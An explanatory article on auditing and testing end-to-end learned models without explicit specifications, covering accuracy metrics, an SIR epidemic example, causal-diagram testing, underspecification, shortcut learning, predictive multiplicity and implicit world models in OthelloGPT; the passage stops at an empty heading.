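# Auditing and testing end-to-end learned models that have no explicit specification

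## How does an end-to-end learned model differ from an explicitly specified one?

An end-to-end learned model takes in raw data, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, and calculates an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. The numbers in this long calculation come from training on examples, and nobody writes down the variables, rules or equations by which the model works. In an explicit model, the older kind, people choose the variables and write down how each depends on the others, so a critic can read the model and challenge it line by line. Examples include equations for the spread of an epidemic, a pension formula and a hospital's written rules for ordering a scan.

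In an audit, an independent examiner assesses how a model reaches its outputs and whether it meets stated requirements. This includes verification, or checking that the system meets its specification (a written statement precise enough to check against), and validation, or checking that the system does what its users need where they use it. An auditor of an explicitly specified model can compare the program with the equations and the equations with the world. When the model is learned end to end, the auditor has the finished model and perhaps its training data, but often very little to compare them with.

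### Training and the usual measures of accuracy

Most end-to-end learned models are neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function to the next layer. These numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, has about 25 million of them. Training usually starts from random parameter values. A program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes and goes on to the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

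*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training as choosing a function f from a family F to roughly minimize the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. X is an input, Y is its correct answer, and the loss is averaged over data from the training source. Developers then test the model's accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not used in training. A good result supports a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from that source, but not about performance for a particular patient or on data from elsewhere.

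Medical studies most often report accuracy as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model could report every risk at twice its true value and keep the same AUROC. Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* for looking at calibration as well. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition.

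Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 50%. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people are ill, it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value is about 8%, even though its AUROC may be the same in both settings.

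### What may be missing: requirements, inner structure, a test oracle

"No explicit specification" can refer to three different gaps, and a model may have one of them without the others.

The gap may lie in the requirements of the task. A hospital could require a model to find 95% of collapsed lungs, on films from any of its scanners, with a false alarm on no more than one healthy patient in twenty. This requirement can be written down even if the model is a neural network. Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe a project at a Brazilian cybersecurity company that specified requirements using an existing checklist of 60 concerns, covering goals, users, infrastructure, data and the model itself. Often, though, the requirements never reach the people who train the model, which *Quality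 Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) gives as a common reason why developers test little beyond accuracy. For vehicles and other machines with learned parts, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements rarely arrive complete and in formal terms. Some requirements cannot be stated formally at all. A driver understands "brake for every pedestrian", but nobody can define a pedestrian as a set of pixel values. *SoK* (2026), on the certification of security products, treats what a requirement for a classifier should assert as an open question.

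A model may also lack a second thing, a statement of its inner structure, meaning which intermediate quantities it computes and how each affects the output. End-to-end learned models lack this by construction. A programmer who reviews the source code of an X-ray classifier will find code that multiplies matrices correctly, but no line that refers to lungs. Romao and colleagues describe the trained model as a specification that comes from data, so the system can misbehave even if the code has no errors.

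Learned models also usually lack a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, the oracle is a calculation by hand. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs without an oracle "non-testable" in 1982, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) includes learned systems among them because they have no defined expected values for new inputs. An oracle does exist in some cases. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about decisions in small artificial worlds, where the states, actions and probabilities are written down. A program called a model checker can compute the exact value of every action in such a world, and the researchers check the language model's answers against those values.

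A model may have clear requirements, an oracle for checking its outputs, or a known inner structure without having all three. For a network that sorts lists of numbers, the whole requirement fits in one sentence and a trivial program can check every output, but nobody has a description of how the network sorts. A hospital can write useful requirements for a chest X-ray network, but the oracle is a later CT scan or a panel of radiologists, who cost money and disagree with one another. An epidemic simulation's inner structure is written down, but nobody can check its prediction of next month's case count until next month.

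The lack of a specification is also a matter of degree. Engineers specify a network's architecture (how many layers, of what kind, in what order), its training data and its loss. These choices fix the training procedure but not the function it will produce. The finished weights describe that function exactly, since anyone who has them can reproduce every output, but they contain no statements that a doctor or an engineer could dispute. Explicit models often contain numbers estimated from data too. An epidemic model may have two, each with a name, a unit and a range of plausible values, whereas a network has millions with none of these. Many models fall in between, such as one whose designers force the predicted risk to rise with age and leave the rest to training.

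### Opacity from learning and opacity from secrecy

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or, separately, because it is proprietary (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, call the first condition intrinsic opacity and mention trade secrets as a source of extrinsic opacity.

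Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest equally well, so the task does not seem to need a model too complex for people to read. Without access to the formula, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in model can put weight on race even when the original does not use it. Publishing the formula would settle whether it includes race. Rudin also calculates that if clerks mistype one survey answer in a hundred, more than half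 of all COMPAS forms will contain an error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding it.

Publishing a large neural network helps an auditor much less. Many developers release their models' weights, but anyone can download and inspect every number without learning why a given input led to a given output. An auditor needs legal access to examine a trade secret, but one who already has a network's weights still needs a method of analysis, and may not have one. Commercial medical models are often both secret and hard to interpret, and a company that releases its files solves only the first problem.

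### An explicit model worked through: the SIR epidemic

The SIR model, which dates to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, is small enough to show in full what an explicitly specified model offers an auditor. It divides a population into a susceptible share S, an infectious share I, and a removed share R, made up of people who have recovered or are otherwise no longer infectious. Its two parameters, the transmission rate b and the average infectious period D, govern the flow between these groups.

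dS/dt = −bSI

dI/dt = bSI − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Every assumption of the SIR model is visible in its equations. The product SI means that everybody mixes with everybody else at the same rate. No term moves people from R back to S, so recovery brings permanent immunity. The term I/D means that infectious people recover at a constant rate, no matter how long they have been ill.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (b − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. A disease with b = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with b = 0.35 per day and D = 10 days. In both cases the number of infectious people doubles about every 2.8 days, so nobody could tell the two diseases apart from early case counts, which can be used to estimate only the difference b − 1/D and not b or D separately.

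The two epidemics are very different. The basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, equals bD, which is 2 for the first disease and 3.5 for the second. (R₀ is unrelated to the removed share R.) Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R₀S). Integrating from a start at which almost everyone is susceptible gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R₀. Infections peak when S falls to 1/R₀, so the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) gives the same result when the initial number of infections is negligible.

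| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate b, per day | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 4 | 10 |
| Early growth, b − 1/D, per day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R₀ = bD | 2 | 3.5 |
| Still susceptible at the peak | 50% | 29% |
| Infectious at the peak | 15% | 36% |
| Infected by the end | 80% | 97% |

In a city of a million people, the two cases differ by about 200,000 infectious people on the worst day. D'Amour and colleagues simulated this problem. They generated an epidemic from the SIR equations, so that the model was correct by construction, and fitted b and D to the early part of the curve. Two fits matched the observed days identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fit the program returned depended on the search's starting value of D.

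The explicit model therefore can't identify the right forecast any better than the data allow, but a reader can see what is wrong and what to do about it. The equations show that the counts determine only b − 1/D, where D is the infectious period, so knowing D would also determine b. Since R₀ = 1 + (growth rate × D), each extra day of infectious period adds 0.25 to R₀ in this example. Researchers can measure D by following patients or tracing contacts. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* uses contact tracing, and links the growth rate to the reproduction number through the time between a person's infection and their infecting someone else.

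The assumption of a constant recovery rate can be replaced in the same way. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a general formula linking growth to the reproduction number, and the result depends strongly on how the times between infections are distributed. For the same growth of 0.25 a day, the formula gives an R₀ of about 1.6 if everyone stays equally infectious for exactly four days, compared with 2 if the infectious period varies widely around an average of four days. For a ten-day period, the corresponding values are 2.7 and 3.5. The simple formula for the peak also fails under such a change. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026), in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, split the infectious period into a chain of stages, which makes its length less variable, and derived approximations for the peak with bounds on their error.

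Suppose someone trains a neural network on the same early counts to predict tomorrow's cases from those of the past two weeks. It can fit the counts very well, because multiplying each day's figure by 1.28 already does. But none of its weights stands for the infectious period, so an epidemiologist who learns from a ward study that D is ten days has nowhere to enter the number. Training several networks from different random starts might produce forecasts that disagree, a sign of what machine-learning researchers call underspecification. The disagreement would be a useful warning, but no one could tell from it that they should measure how long patients stay infectious.

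### Testing the assumptions in a causal diagram

Many explicit models in medicine and the social sciences start as just a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, without equations. Even a model this simple can have testable implications, which are consequences that an observation or experiment could contradict. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) says that written causal assumptions should be transparent and testable, so that an analyst can judge whether they are plausible and find out whether they fit the data and, if not, which ones need repair.

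A rule called d-separation connects the arrows to the data. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. If the path runs through a middle variable that passes an influence along, or that causes both its neighbours, holding that variable fixed blocks the path. If two arrows meet head to head at a variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable (or anything it causes) fixed opens it. If a set of variables blocks every path between X and Y, X and Y must be statistically independent when that set is held fixed.

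*Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) offers an example with three variables: caffeine, courseload and grades. Someone proposes that extra caffeine has no direct effect on grades. In the simplest diagram of this proposal, a heavy courseload leads students to drink more coffee and also lowers their grades, and no arrow joins coffee to grades. Suppose half the students have a heavy load. Of these, 80% drink a lot of coffee and 30% earn high grades. Of the other students, 20% drink a lot of coffee and 60% earn high grades. If the diagram is right, 36% of the coffee drinkers and 54% of the rest will earn high grades, but this gap will disappear among students with the same load. If heavy-load students who drink coffee still do worse than heavy-load students who don't, the diagram is wrong, and an obvious possible mistake is the missing arrow between coffee and grades.

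Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a rival diagram may pass too. A diagram in which coffee enables students to take more courses, and the courses then lower their grades, implies exactly the same independence, so these data cannot be used to distinguish the two. Some diagrams cannot be tested this way at all. In Pearl's three-variable example, a third factor affects both a treatment and its outcome, and the treatment also affects the outcome. Because an arrow joins every pair of variables, the diagram implies no independence, and observational data can neither support nor refute its assumptions. Missing arrows make a diagram testable. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a diagram's testable implications, says that diagrams with fewer arrows generally make more predictions and are easier to falsify.

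Diagrams of real systems can fail many of these tests. Naskinova, Kolev and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure*, used prior knowledge to draw a diagram of blood sugar, blood pressure, weight and related measures. They derived 51 independencies from it and checked them in a large US health survey, where only 5 held. With more than 25,000 people, even a trivially small correlation is enough to fail the test, and some of the failures seem to be of this kind. Waist size and systolic blood pressure, for example, kept a correlation of −0.041 after adjustment, below the 0.05 that the researchers set as the mark of practical importance. Fasting glucose and HbA1c, however, had a correlation of 0.80. Both measure blood sugar, and the diagram wrongly implied that they would be independent once other variables were held fixed. The team then used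 a model that treats the two as indicators of one underlying state.

Fehr and colleagues took a diagram of the causes of cognitive impairment from the scientific literature and tested it on data from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's disease study. After reviewing the failures, they added 13 connections. They used the same data to find and repair the faults, so the final diagram's better fit is not independent confirmation. When they then estimated the strength of each arrow, they found that greater age appeared to slightly lower the chance of cognitive impairment, which they flagged as conflicting with what neurologists know. A reader can find this error by looking at one coefficient. An end-to-end network would have no separate coefficient for the effect of age on impairment, so an auditor would have to detect the same error through its effects on the outputs.

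### Where explicit models fall short

These episodes also show that explicit models are often wrong. Writing a model down makes its mistakes easier to find if somebody looks, but does not prevent them. It also does not guarantee that the parameters can be recovered from the available data, as the SIR example shows.

Explicit models can also be too large to check easily. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 health studies that reported using causal diagrams. The diagrams averaged 12 variables and 29 arrows, with a maximum of 99 arrows. Few readers will assess 99 causal claims one by one, let alone the further claims made by leaving arrows out. Only 62% of the articles made a diagram available, and an auditor can no more inspect an unavailable explicit model than they can inspect COMPAS.

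Medical researchers tried written rules for years before turning to learned models. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s, was the first major attempt to imitate clinical reasoning with if-then statements from experts, and such programs could print the steps behind each conclusion. INTERNIST-1, which reached maturity in the 1980s, ranked possible diagnoses. Quinn and colleagues, who recount this history, describe knowledge-based systems as transparent but ineffective on complex problems. By the end of the 1980s, the burden of maintaining these systems had begun to outweigh their usefulness. Early neural networks were not an obvious improvement, and in the 1990s they did not necessarily outperform ordinary regression.

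Complex learned models still often have only a small advantage on tables with meaningful columns. Rudin reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while a readable model helped the team find errors in the data and so improve the predictions. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

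A chest X-ray is a grid of millions of brightness values, none of which means anything alone. The same pneumonia can appear higher or lower, fainter or denser, behind a rib or beside the heart, in a patient who is standing or lying down. Radiologists recognise it, but their textbooks describe it in words such as "patchy" and "hazy", and nobody has managed to turn those words into adequate rules over pixels. For decades, engineers compromised by writing programs to compute features they believed to be relevant, such as edges, textures and the outline of the lung, and fitting a simple classifier to the results. An auditor could inspect each feature, but the classifier could not use any information the features left out. Networks that learn their own features from the pixels removed that limit and proved more accurate, but they no longer contained the hand-built features that an auditor could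 have checked.

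## Why does high accuracy on held-out data not settle how a model will behave?

Networks that learn their own features displaced systems with hand-built features because they scored higher on held-out data, so it matters what we can infer from such a score. Suppose a model is correct for 950 of 1,000 held-out patients. If they are a random sample from some population, the model's accuracy on further patients from that population is very likely between about 93.5% and 96.5%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds even for a network that nobody understands.

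Accuracy on held-out data measures only a model's average performance on the population the data came from. Suppose 40 of 1,000 held-out scans came from an old scanner. Model A makes 50 mistakes, at the same rate on both kinds of scan. Model B misreads all 40 scans from the old scanner and 10 of the others. Both score 95%. At a clinic where the old scanner produces half the scans, model A would still score 95%, but model B would score just under 50%.

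Classical theory limits how far the accuracy of a model f can move between a training population P and a new population Q:

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q)

Here d can be the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If the two clinics differ only in their mix of scanners, d is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, so accuracy may fall by up to 46 points. Model A loses nothing and model B loses 45.5 points, so the bound holds for both but doesn't distinguish between them.

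### Underspecification, structural failure and shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues wrote the founding study of this problem in practical systems. Write R_P(f) for the expected loss of a function f on the training population. Some functions in the family F open to the training procedure come within a small tolerance ε of the lowest achievable loss:

F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless where they all behave alike. It becomes a problem when the model is applied to a population Q on which the losses R_Q(f) vary widely across F*, because held-out accuracy gives no basis for choosing among its members. The two epidemics with the same early growth and different peaks were an example with only two parameters.

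A model can also fail because the best predictor on the training data has to use a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure, and cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may have drawn a mark because of something the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on those photographs must use the ink. In practice, the network would be given photographs of lesions that no doctor had marked yet. Retraining would not help, because every model with a top score would have the same defect. Under underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may be fine, but retraining can replace a good model with a bad one.

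Both kinds of failure can involve shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define these as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, so it had learned the position rule.

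This network was fully connected, so it had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere, could not have learned this shortcut. Because the architecture made the position rule easy to learn, retraining the same network would probably produce the same rule. Agreement among retrained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned what their designers intended, though disagreement is good evidence that the training did not fully determine what they would learn.

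### Retraining the same model and stress-testing the results

To look for such disagreement, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, changing only something few people would consider a design decision. Usually this was the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They confirmed that the resulting models scored almost the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check whether a model meets a stated expectation.

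They used three kinds of test. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type, and compares accuracy between the groups. A shifted test measures average accuracy on data, such as photographs from a new camera, that researchers collect or create to differ from the training data in a known way. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and checks how each output changes. For instance, if moving the times in a patient's records by six hours should not affect the diagnosis, the predicted risk should stay the same.

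The shifted test in medical imaging used a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers took a network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on retinal photographs. Ten versions differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, where the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual rates of disease.

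The stratified test, on ten versions of a model for skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between versions than overall accuracy did, but accuracy on small groups varies more by chance. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to measure this effect, only one of the four types they examined still stood out (p = 0.03, from 798 images). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time, and they present the finding as exploratory.

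The contrastive test used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead from electronic health records. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (a design for sequences of events). On a scale that combines missed cases with false alarms, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6.

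Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these records, but the timing of blood tests was informative because most patients have blood taken on the morning round, while doctors order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them. The researchers shifted each patient's records in time and then also deleted every blood test outside a basic panel of seven. Performance fell and differed more between versions of the model. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The test is imperfect because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted tests contain some medical information, but that would not explain why two identically trained models reacted so differently.

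Underspecification also occurs in linear models, such as scores that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so analysts usually pick one to represent each cluster, and the choice barely affects accuracy on the training population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores with different representatives, using records of mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. All performed about equally well on other British participants. On participants classed as non-British, errors varied far more from score to score, and a score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). Anyone could read every coefficient in these models, but the training data could not distinguish the variants that affect eye pressure from those merely inherited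 with them.

The team also analysed a simplified network mathematically, in the limit of very many neurons and data points. For any one trained network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely affected an equally accurate network with different random weights.

### How often equally accurate models disagree about a patient

Two models that each classify 95% of patients correctly can disagree on up to 10% of them. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this creates a practical ambiguity, because a user with two conflicting predictions can take only one action.

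Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image to measure this problem. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

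A patient counts toward the 50% if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so any two models could disagree about fewer than half the patients. The ultrasound dataset also had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Accuracy there differed by up to 16 points between models, but the researchers' main statistical test still could not separate them. In such a case, models count as "equally valid" partly because the test set is too small to show which is better. A second test, which compares two models image by image, found more differences. For one architecture on abdominal CT scans, it distinguished all but 12% of the models from the best one.

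Disagreement between training runs can also affect which system appears better. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compared two systems that outline brain tumours. In scans from an outside source, changing only the random seed of one component affected results on the tumour core as much as switching systems did, so a single training run could have put either system ahead. For the tumour as a whole, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system.

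*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a logistic regression, using data from more than 250,000 intensive care admissions. The models' AUROCs differed by reliably more than a preset minimum in nine of 158 patient groups chosen in advance. Only one group, patients with heart diagnoses, was both large enough and clearly affected on an index that also accounts for how often patients die. But the regression's overall AUROC was 0.049 below the best candidate's, and the study had allowed a gap of only 0.02 between equally good models, so some of the disagreement may reflect one model being worse. Both models also used 15 chosen variables instead of raw data, so the study illustrates an audit method more than it measures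 disagreement among end-to-end models.

Copies of larger pretrained models disagree with each other less, mainly because they make fewer mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both on ordinary photographs, digitally degraded ones, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

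| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy, pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Spread between copies, pixelated (standard deviation) | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Accuracy, contrast altered | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Spread between copies, contrast altered | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Spread between copies, ObjectNet | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
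| Disagreement between two copies, ordinary photographs of the ObjectNet classes | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Two of the 30 copies of BiT disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures, even though their average accuracies were almost the same. The copies shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure any disagreement that repeating the pretraining would cause.

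Repeating a model's pretraining can change its behavior even when its accuracy barely changes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. Models that different developers build on one public pretrained model may therefore agree because they inherit the same chance results of its pretraining. BERT, with 340 million parameters, is small by present standards.

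Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 10 and 13 points, respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement barely changed, so a larger network seems to improve agreement only where it also reduces error.

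### Accuracy inside and outside the training data often rises together

There is good evidence that held-out accuracy is more informative than this suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models when the data were two collections of small images of everyday objects, and 98.4% when the second source was satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

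Someone choosing between a mediocre model and a good one should therefore usually take the one with the better held-out score. But the score should not be read as the accuracy to expect on the new data, which was often substantially lower. Miller and colleagues' finding is also compatible with underspecification, because they compared models whose accuracy varied widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy nearly constant and studied the differences that remained. A hospital choosing among several products that all score about 95% is in the situation D'Amour and colleagues studied.

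In some cases, models with the same held-out accuracy perform very differently on data from a new source. Miller and colleagues report that, among models trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals, those with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from another hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not make held-out accuracy a better predictor of accuracy on the new slides. Adding strong artificial variation to the training images reduced the spread in scores but did not eliminate it.

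A high correlation can also hide an opposite pattern within the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on a collection from another source. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new collection was 0.86. They then used a program to search for a subset of the new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the collection, the correlation was −0.60, so models with better held-out accuracy tended to do worse. On the other 23%, those models must have done enough better to reverse the overall trend.

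A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the controls matter. The researchers measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the search, and the result held when those models came from different families of architecture. Random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. One category of disease of the lung's lining was somewhat more common among them (68% against 61%), and the sex and race of the patients also differed, but these differences don't establish which cue the models were using.

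Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without training them on the X-rays. The models' correlation on the selected images was 0.94. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of X-rays may have been new to the models, or both may already have been in their training data.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight line is so common because most popular test collections keep the misleading cues intact, so a model that depends on them still does well. If cows stand on grass in both the old and the new photographs, a model that detects only grass passes both tests. The pattern can also depend on label quality. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was a partly reliable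 clue. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were. In a similar experiment on satellite images, stopping training before the model had memorised the wrong labels restored the positive relation.

### What can narrow the choice of model

More data from the same source make the estimate of R_P more precise but cannot distinguish two rules that agree on everything the source produces. Another million star and moon pictures with the old layout would fit the position rule as well as the shape rule. Real data usually contain a few exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. But if a cue misleads in one case in a thousand, a model that follows it loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets contain many shortcut opportunities.

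Pictures with stars in random positions would rule out the position rule, so varying the right feature helps more than simply adding pictures. Variety can also help with unfamiliar cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images with misleading cues. As the number of kinds of cue increased, both models became more accurate on images with kinds they had not met in fine-tuning, but less accurate on ordinary images.

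Another approach is to train on data from several sources with methods designed to favour patterns that hold in all of them. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), such methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ideal model that did not use that correlation.

Ensembles, or groups of models used together, can reveal which predictions depend on the seed. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten models, accepted a diagnosis only if all of them agreed, and left the remaining patients to human experts. The accepted diagnoses were more often correct. However, requiring agreement does not catch an error that every model makes, and all the models gave the same wrong answer for some chest X-rays. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that if some members of F*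 generalise badly, averaging predictions across members may do worse under stress than using one carefully chosen member.

They recommend adding requirements that select among the equally accurate models. Such requirements need not reduce accuracy. When they retrained the kidney model without time-of-day information, it matched the original on held-out data, so the original did not need that cue. Hiding the ink on the skin photographs, however, would lower the held-out score, because the ink helps predict the diagnosis in that data. In either case, someone who knows how hospitals work has to identify the cue and state that the model must not depend on it.

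## Does a model that predicts well learn the rules of its domain?

Researchers had to suspect that the kidney model relied on the time of day before they could find out that it did, because nobody has a full list of the rules by which patients fall ill. In a board game or a simulated solar system, every rule is written down. Researchers can train a network only on sequences from such a domain, then check its implicit world model, which is whatever representation of the domain's states and rules it acquired in training.

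### Othello and taxi routes

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer (the kind of network used in modern language models), to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it has 25 million parameters. They gave it neither the rules nor a view of the board, but when *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested it, its top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%.

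Li's team used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separately trained classifier that predicts something of interest (here, the contents of a square) from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for an input. The best probes were right about 88% to 98% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a flexible probe might be working out the board itself from activations that only record the moves. Two other findings make this less likely. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple linear probe was enough if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Li's team had also edited the activations as if a disc had changed sides, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *MetaOthello* (2026) successfully repeated such edits in networks trained on more than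 one version of the rules.

These results depend on the training games. OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, also tested a version trained on championship games. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), that version could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games once a small fraction of its moves had been swapped for other legal ones. Cao and colleagues found that even the version trained on random games follows the rules less well as a game goes on, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1% by move 58.

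In the 2024 paper's better-known experiment, transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York almost always proposed legal turns. But the street map implied by their routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models often failed to complete a valid route when forced to take detours.

### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

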